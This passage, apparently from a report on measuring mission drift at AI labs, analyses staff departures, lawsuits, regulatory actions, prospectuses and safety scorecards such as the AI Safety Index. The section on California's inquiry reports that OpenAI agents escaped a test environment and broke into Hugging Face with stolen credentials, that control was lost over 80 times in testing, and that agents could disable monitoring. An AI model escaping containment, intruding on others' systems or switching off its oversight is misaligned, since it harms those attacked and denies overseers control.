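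Equity can also determine when people leave. If many employees wait for their shares to vest and then leave together, attrition will jump for reasons unrelated to what the lab did that month. The same may happen at Anthropic after its stock market listing, once employees can sell their shares. Comparing safety staff with other staff who joined at the same time would help, since both groups can sell their shares on similar dates.

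### Moves from one lab to another

Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, whose founders had made the same move in 2021. SignalFire estimated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI.

Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may reflect sorting more than decline. If people who worry most about safety prefer to work together, some will move even if neither lab changes. Each move leaves the industry with the same number of safety researchers, although OpenAI has fewer and perhaps less internal criticism. Many engineers may have moved simply because they expected Anthropic's shares to rise faster.

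Sorting should produce a fairly steady flow of departures. A sudden increase after a decision, especially among people who had joined years earlier and been content, would be better evidence of drift. The 2024 departures from OpenAI look more like a sudden increase, since they came in the months after the board crisis. But Anthropic was also growing quickly, so it could offer these people jobs that hadn't existed when they joined OpenAI.

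### The labs' replies in 2026

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than earlier ones. By September 13, his first post had 169 million views, according to paddo, who puts Leike's at 6 million and Sharma's at about 1 million. Views are a poor measure of how serious a complaint is, since all three gave broadly similar warnings. A count of safety staff departures would also exclude Coxon, because he worked on training models.

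The response from people who still worked at the labs was unusual. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

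Serving employees have reasons to protect their employer, so their agreement makes Coxon's account of what staff believe much more reliable. It is weaker evidence of drift, because the fear is not new. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher already put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent. Marks's remark about commercial pressure is more relevant to drift, but he was describing AI developers in general and didn't say that the pressure had grown.

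Hirschman argued in 1970 that easy exit can weaken voice, but in a 1993 article he described how people leaving East Germany in 1989 had prompted others to stay and protest. Something similar may have happened after Coxon's post. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after the post, which grew when AI companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. But staff had already begun to speak up in July, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The number of signatures suggests that people at the labs could still object without resigning, which is mildly reassuring.

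The companies' official replies added little. OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Neither company said how many safety staff had joined and left, although those figures would have been easy to supply and much more informative.

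Amodei went further and told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed, while Amodei wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress. In September paddo judged that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That now looks too harsh, given the delay Anthropic announced in November, although crediting Coxon with the delay would go too far.

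## Court records, regulators and outside assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic could decline to say how many safety staff they had lost because nobody who asked could make them answer. Courts and regulators can compel answers, and a few outside assessors now work inside both labs. A lab has less control over evidence from these sources than over its own publications, although the lawyers in a case also choose what to present.

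### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He later sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, arguing that the turn to profit betrayed the nonprofit's mission. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

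Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict is not evidence for or against drift. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to catching slow drift, because the time limit for suing usually starts when the plaintiff could have discovered the wrong and may run out before the pattern is obvious.

The documents are more useful than the verdict. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it did not have to share its science. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), in response to an earlier lawsuit. Yet in its tax form for 2016, the nonprofit promised to "openly share our plans and capabilities". OpenAI's later secrecy was therefore less of a change in its leaders' intentions than the tax forms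 suggest. Its public statements differed from its leaders' plans almost from the start, which is decoupling more than drift.

In private notes from late 2017, unsealed before the trial, Brockman worried that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if they became a benefit corporation months later. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken the notes out of context and had himself wanted a for-profit under his control. The notes are rare direct evidence of motive. They show that a founder was considering a new legal form more than a year before OpenAI created its for-profit arm, but they don't show that he had given up on benefiting humanity.

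The case also exposed conflicts of interest. According to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, an energy company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. OpenAI also signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares.

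The site calls this self-dealing, but the holdings alone don't prove it. To show that anyone favored a company he partly owned, a researcher would need the prices of rival offers and a record of who took part in each decision. Still, the holdings are hard to reconcile with the Charter's pledge to minimize conflicts of interest, and outsiders could not have added them up from what OpenAI publishes.

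Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee had requested was the most useful on safety decisions. Sutskever's deposition is relevant to how OpenAI handled internal objections. He said he had sent the independent directors a long memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of its evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati. This confirms that a senior objection reached the board, but the accusation is largely secondhand and no court has ruled on it.

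### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to an unnamed source in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

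The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive conduct, so it can compare what the labs told customers about their safeguards with what their internal records show. This comparison tests for decoupling with far better evidence than outsiders normally have. The FTC has not yet publicly verified any of the labs' claims, because it generally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

The investigation is itself weak evidence of drift. The FTC's chair also co-leads President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms.

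### California's inquiry and lawsuit

State officials were the first to act on the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states wanted answers from OpenAI about the attack. The states also told OpenAI to preserve all related material, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This instruction makes the records more likely to survive until someone can read them, though it doesn't prove anything about OpenAI.

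California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On November 16 it sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's Office sets out the state's case in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court has ruled on it.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
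|---|---|---|
| The July attack | Agents escaped a test environment, then used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before |
| Other incidents | It told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint | OpenAI refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about |
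| Monitoring | It reported in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Its public assurances about oversight were misleading |
| Cooperation | It published a technical report and an independent one, and has engaged with the attorney general | It answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages |

OpenAI's spokesperson also said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

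The figure of 80 incidents would be hard to get any other way, but it comes without dates or a denominator. Eighty losses of control in a thousand tests would be far more alarming than eighty in a million. Even a rising yearly count might only mean that OpenAI had become better at noticing incidents.

The disclosure about monitoring is more directly useful. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors all standard internal use of its coding agents. That may be true, but monitoring that an agent can switch off protects people less than the answer suggested.

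California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Both claims bear closely on drift. The claim about culture nearly matches Ebrahim and colleagues' definition of drift, though California would also have to show that OpenAI once had different priorities. The claim about internal policies is easier to prove, and internal test records could settle it.

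California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not charity law, so a win for the state would not amount to a finding that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, money returned to those who lost it, and an order to change OpenAI's practices, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

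The attorney general's 2025 agreement with OpenAI already entitled his office to regular meetings with senior staff. If OpenAI did withhold the full list of incidents, that right was less useful for getting information than it appeared.

### What state law makes labs report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's emergency services office within 15 days, but they don't have to tell the public. The Hugging Face attack fell outside this requirement. As KQED explains in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

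When KQED wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind had disclosed nothing similar, which could mean it had no such incidents or kept them private. Comparing the labs by disclosed incidents would therefore penalize the candid ones.

SB 53 is more useful for tracking commitments. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and give reasons when they make a material change. A lab can still legally weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons, but the change is then easier to date. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and report those concerns to directors at least quarterly. This creates records of internal objections, but outsiders can't see them.

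After the attack, OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. This is mild evidence against drift, since audits would limit what the company could hide. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI kept supporting a bill once its details became burdensome for the company.

### Reports to stockholders, and who can sue

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. At least once every two years, such a company must give its stockholders a statement covering:

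- the objectives its board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about whether it met the objectives
- an assessment of its success

The board of a Delaware public benefit corporation chooses both the objectives and the standards used to assess the company's public benefit. Delaware law doesn't require the company to publish the assessment or have an outsider check it, though the company's own charter or bylaws may. A company could therefore set easy goals and meet all of them.

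The statements would be most revealing when read in sequence, because a reader with two consecutive statements could notice if a board dropped a standard just as the company was about to fail it. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a public report on the mission every year, which is more than Delaware requires. Anthropic will find it hard to keep a statement private now that anyone can buy its shares.

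Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over neglect of the mission. The minimum is 2 percent of the shares at an unlisted company, and 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less, at a listed one.

Anthropic's listing therefore made a suit much easier to bring. At a value of $2 trillion, 2 percent of the company would be $40 billion, but the minimum holding is now $2 million. OpenAI is still unlisted, so the 2 percent minimum applies. Based on the value of the Foundation's shares at the end of 2025, that was about $11 billion, which hardly anyone outside its largest investors could meet.

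Such a suit would still be hard to win. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and choose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Releasing a model early because a rival was about to release one would probably meet that standard. But a suit that survived its early stages could force the company to hand over documents, which may be more useful to a researcher than the ruling. Stockholders with a proper purpose can also ask to inspect some records, such as board minutes, which could show whether directors heard a safety objection and how they responded.

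### What a prospectus adds

Investors who lose money can sue over a false or misleading statement about an important fact in a prospectus. The company can be liable even if the error was innocent, and its directors and bankers can be liable unless they checked the statement with reasonable care. The threat of these suits is the main reason to trust the document, because regulators do not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that none has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

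Statements in a prospectus are more reliable when investors could sue over a mistake. Anthropic's description of who elects its directors is precise enough for that. The same page refers to a "commitment" to AI safety, which is probably too vague for a court to let investors sue over it. The prospectus is therefore good evidence of control rights and finances but poor evidence of dedication to the mission. It also discloses that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, a status that exempts a company from some rules on independent directors.

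Liability also encourages companies to list everything that might go wrong. A warning that the mission could conflict with profit protects Anthropic from lawsuits, so researchers shouldn't read it as an admission. Changes between filings will be more informative. As a listed company, Anthropic has to report every quarter and every year, which will give outsiders a regular series of documents to compare. OpenAI's tax forms allow similar comparisons, but the wording of Anthropic's filings carries more legal risk.

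### Assessors inside the labs

None of these legal sources was designed to produce a figure for a lab's safety share, and none has, but embedded assessors might. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations.

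| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Each publishes independently |
| What the lab can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

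METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger because employee-like access lets an assessor find things it didn't know to ask for. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. At OpenAI, an agreed scope could leave out the records that matter most for drift. But four organizations with different methods may catch things one would miss.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. METR can publish its findings, though, while bank examiners usually keep theirs confidential.

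Because METR works at both labs, it could in principle measure safety compute at each under one definition, which no outsider has done. It could also check whether a lab ran the tests its framework requires, and whether managers answered staff who objected to a release. Both arrangements are less than two months old, so it is too early to judge them by what METR has verified.

Redactions are also worth tracking. A lab has good reason to keep the design of a chip cluster confidential, but a percentage of compute reveals much less. If a lab removed that percentage from a report, readers would learn something about the lab from the redaction, provided the assessor could say what kind of information was missing.

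## Scorecards that combine many indicators

Few readers have time to follow tax forms, safety frameworks, board appointments and court testimony at several labs. Some groups therefore combine the evidence into a single grade or score, called a composite. Making one takes four steps:

1. Choose the indicators.
2. Score each organization on them.
3. Decide how much weight each indicator gets.
4. Add up or average the weighted scores.

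### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators are test results, such as scores on safety benchmarks, while others require judgment, such as whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 and gave it to seven outside experts.

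The experts read the evidence for a domain and give each company a letter grade, weighing the indicators as they see fit. They don't publish a score for each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0), averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. Not every expert grades every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

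Weighting domains equally can still give their indicators unequal weights. Information Sharing has ten indicators and Safety Frameworks has four. If the experts gave every indicator within a domain equal weight, each one in Safety Frameworks would count two and a half times as much as each one in Information Sharing.

Some indicators may also be poor measures of safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

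Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes developers who release their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to some indicators, such as whether customers can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, but a poor excuse for not having a safety framework, which Mistral could publish whether or not it releases its models openly.

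### Why the totals hardly moved

The Future of Life Institute says that keeping its indicators largely stable lets it track how companies' practices change. The table compares the summer 2026 grades with those in the previous edition, from winter 2025.

| Winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.67 to 2.66 | 2.31 to 2.28 | 2.08 to 2.01 |
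| Overall grade | C+ to C+ | C+ to C | C to C |
| Risk Assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | C+ to C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ to B- | C- to C | C to C |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ to B- | C+ to C+ | C+ to C |
| Existential Safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | D to D |
| Governance and Accountability | B- to B | C+ to C | C- to C- |
| Information Sharing | A- to B+ | B to B- | C to B- |

OpenAI's lower overall grade means very little. The institute appears to round down, so a score has to reach 2.3 to earn a C+, and OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 to just below that. The report's table gives OpenAI a C, but its text gives a C+. If four experts graded each domain, lowering one of those 24 grades by a single step would reduce the overall score by about 0.01, so two or three such changes would explain the whole fall.

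The text of the summer report is much more critical than its totals. It finds that the leading labs weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose, even though one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Both judgments can be right, because the grades measure a company's current practice, not how it has changed. The four indicators in Safety Frameworks cover how well a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risks. None measures whether it has withdrawn a promise. The reviewers still considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and gave it credit for its provisions for outside review. Anthropic had also kept its existing safeguards.

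Averaging also hides change. All six of Anthropic's domain grades moved, four up and two down, but its total moved by only 0.01. The largest falls were in Risk Assessment, where both Anthropic and OpenAI dropped from a B to a C+. The reviewers noted that no company had tested the flagship model covered by the index in a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. They also noted that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after broad internal use. A reader interested in drift would learn more from Risk Assessment than from the total.

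Changes in the panel could easily have affected the scores as much as changes at the labs. Six of the seven experts had served on the eight-member winter panel. Suppose those six gave a lab a C+ (2.3) in every domain both times, the two who left had given it a B- (2.7), and the newcomer gave it a C (2.0). The lab's score would fall from 2.40 to 2.26, twice the largest change at any of the three labs, even though nobody had changed their mind. The institute could check for this effect by publishing a separate average for the six experts who served both times.

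The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two to the Current Harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in that domain still rose. The reviewers explicitly considered military work only when grading Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped bans on military use. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, outsiders can't work out what the grades would have been under the old list.

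The totals are therefore reasonable evidence that the three labs' practices, as the panel sees them, stayed at about the same level between November 2025 and June 2026. They are poor evidence on drift over a longer period, because the index is only in its fourth edition and can't be used to compare any lab with its early years.

### A report card written by critics

In October 2026, the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* judged OpenAI against the law and the terms of the restructuring agreement signed a year earlier.

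The site seems to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations. The *OpenAI Report Card* quotes "our" May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, and the quotation closely matches the letter described in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Some members had signed an earlier petition about OpenAI's charitable assets. Its signatories included the Omidyar Network, the California Endowment and several unions, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

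The coalition wants the attorney general to revisit the agreement and order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. An unfavorable report would help the coalition's case, which is a reason to check the report's verdicts against the documents.

The method is well suited to measuring drift because the agreement provides a fixed baseline that OpenAI can't change alone. Some of the terms have deadlines, so anyone can check, for example, whether OpenAI added the required director on time, though whether it met the intent of that rule is a matter of judgment.

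The verdict on safety is less well supported. The site says OpenAI removed safety from its mission in the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams since. But two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the October 2025 restructuring. The other two are Mission Alignment and Preparedness, which the site says OpenAI dissolved just before the attack on Hugging Face. The site's more detailed text correctly says the four closures took place over roughly two years.

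The site cites a term that would be a better test. It requires the Foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. Not For Private Gain raised doubts about compliance in September but added that much of the relevant information isn't public, so the fairest verdict is "unknown".

In an earlier statement, Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware. A researcher could mark each one every year as met, unmet or impossible to verify. The resulting list would be less striking than a report card, but two people with different opinions of OpenAI could probably agree on most of the marks.

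Periodic scorecards also go out of date. The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Report Card appeared before California accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims in a lawsuit (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created it, and a board of mostly professors advises them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had settled the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his work.

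The scoring in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is much easier to follow than the AI Safety Index's. Companies can earn one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two team members scored every company separately and agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 decisions. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

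The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In the latest edition, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google lost 6 and OpenAI lost 14. All three labs are in a middle group of seven companies that scored between 26 and 46. Among the six companies scored in all three years, OpenAI fell from second place to the bottom two, and Anthropic rose from the lower half to second.

The team had largely rewritten the test, so the fall in scores is not clear evidence of a retreat from openness. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and 36 were altered versions of old ones. The team also made several indicators stricter. Stanford University (2025) noted the change in criteria when it reported the fall.

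The average also fell because the team scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and these four companies averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

Anthropic's loss of 5 points is especially hard to interpret. The company prepared its own report for the 2024 edition, but the researchers had to assemble one for it in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports. OpenAI prepared its own in 2025 and still lost 14 points, so its decline is somewhat more convincing.

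The best evidence of drift in this index is information that a company once disclosed and then withheld. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training, but in 2025 it did not. It had therefore become less open on those points, whether or not the index's total scores are comparable between years. The researchers could publish a list of such reversals for every company.

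Transparency is also only one part of a mission, so IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, doesn't show that IBM is the company most committed to benefiting humanity. The index is most relevant to OpenAI, because OpenAI promised in its early tax forms to share its plans and capabilities openly.

### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

Giving every indicator one point is still a choice of weights. Suppose a scorecard rates two labs from 0 to 4 in three areas:

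| | Testing | Governance | Keeping promises | Equal weights | Half the weight on promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| Lab B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.50 |

Lab A comes first with equal weights. If keeping promises counts for half of the total and the other two areas for a quarter each, Lab A scores 4 × ¼ + 3 × ¼ + 1 × ½ = 2.25 and falls behind Lab B, even though neither lab has done anything differently.

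The same problem affects trends. Suppose a lab had Lab B's ratings five years ago and has Lab A's today. With equal weights, its score rose from 2.33 to 2.67, but with the other weights it fell from 2.50 to 2.25. Whether the lab has drifted depends on how much keeping promises matters to its mission, and no calculation can determine that. Data envelopment analysis, described earlier for sheltered workshops, doesn't require a single set of weights, but it can miss this kind of change.

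Weights matter less when one organization leads in almost every domain. Anthropic leads in five of the AI Safety Index's six domains, so only very lopsided weights would put OpenAI first. Publishing a scorecard's ranking under several sets of weights would show how robust it is.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. An indicator usually works because it tends to accompany the thing it stands for. For example, companies that listen to worried employees are probably more likely to have a good whistleblowing policy. But once a scorecard gives points for the policy, a company that ignores its employees can write one too, and the policy becomes weaker evidence of how the company behaves.

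The AI Safety Index partly guards against this by also looking at each company's record. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. An index based only on policies would have missed this gap, though the finding doesn't show that the AI Safety Index caused it.

Labs seem to pay attention to these scores. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he has an interest in saying so. The transparency index offers better evidence, since companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for its 2024 edition.

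That was mostly a success, since the index was meant to encourage disclosure. Goodhart's law is a smaller problem when an indicator measures the goal directly than when it is a proxy. Even so, earlier editions gave points for disclosures of little use, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The researchers responded by raising the standard, which made it harder to earn points with empty answers but also harder to compare scores across years.

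Measurement can also damage a mission directly. *The dark side of impact measurement* (Golbspan Lutz, Delgado and Petrini, 2024) used 18 interviews to model how social enterprises in the Global South cope with demands to measure their social impact. It concluded that these demands raised the expectations of different parties and created difficulties that got in the way of the social mission, causing unintended mission drift.

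Eighteen interviews can't show how often this happens, and the enterprises were very different from a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Large labs can easily handle the paperwork. The greater danger for them is probably that safety staff will spend time on whatever earns a grade and neglect work that no scorecard covers.

### What a scorecard for drift would need

None of the three scorecards was designed mainly to measure drift, and each lacks something that such a measure would need.

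| | AI Safety Index | OpenAI Report Card | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | No, it grades current practice | Yes, for the terms of the 2025 agreement | No, it scores current disclosure |
| Stable definitions | 35 indicators kept, 2 added | No second edition yet | 9 of 100 indicators unchanged |
| Published weights | Between domains only | Separate verdicts on each subject | Yes, one point each |
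| Withdrawn promises | In the text, but not scored separately | Some, mixed with other criticism | A few examples |

The baseline should be a dated set of documents for each lab, with archived copies. The set might include the 2018 Charter for OpenAI and the 2023 safety framework for Anthropic. A researcher who prefers another starting point could then repeat the exercise and see whether the answer changes.

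A scorecard needs stable definitions, but it also needs new indicators as the technology changes. Its makers can have both by scoring companies on the old and new lists side by side for at least one edition. They should make the same kind of comparison when reviewers leave or new companies join.

A scorecard's makers should publish its weights before scoring begins, so that nobody can adjust them to produce a preferred ranking. They should also publish every score that goes into the total, so that readers who think existential safety matters more than information sharing can recalculate the total with their own weights.

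The record of withdrawn promises should stay outside the total, so that a better grade for something else can't offset it. Each entry would give the old wording, the new wording, the date, the lab's reason and anything it promised instead. Compiling the record would take a lot of work, but AI can help. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for disclosures by six companies. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. The researchers still had to check its findings for relevance. Another reason for people to check the results is that the agent ran on Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was one of the six companies.

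The same record should list the promises a lab has made, kept and restored, because the lab with the fewest broken promises may have made fewer promises than the others.
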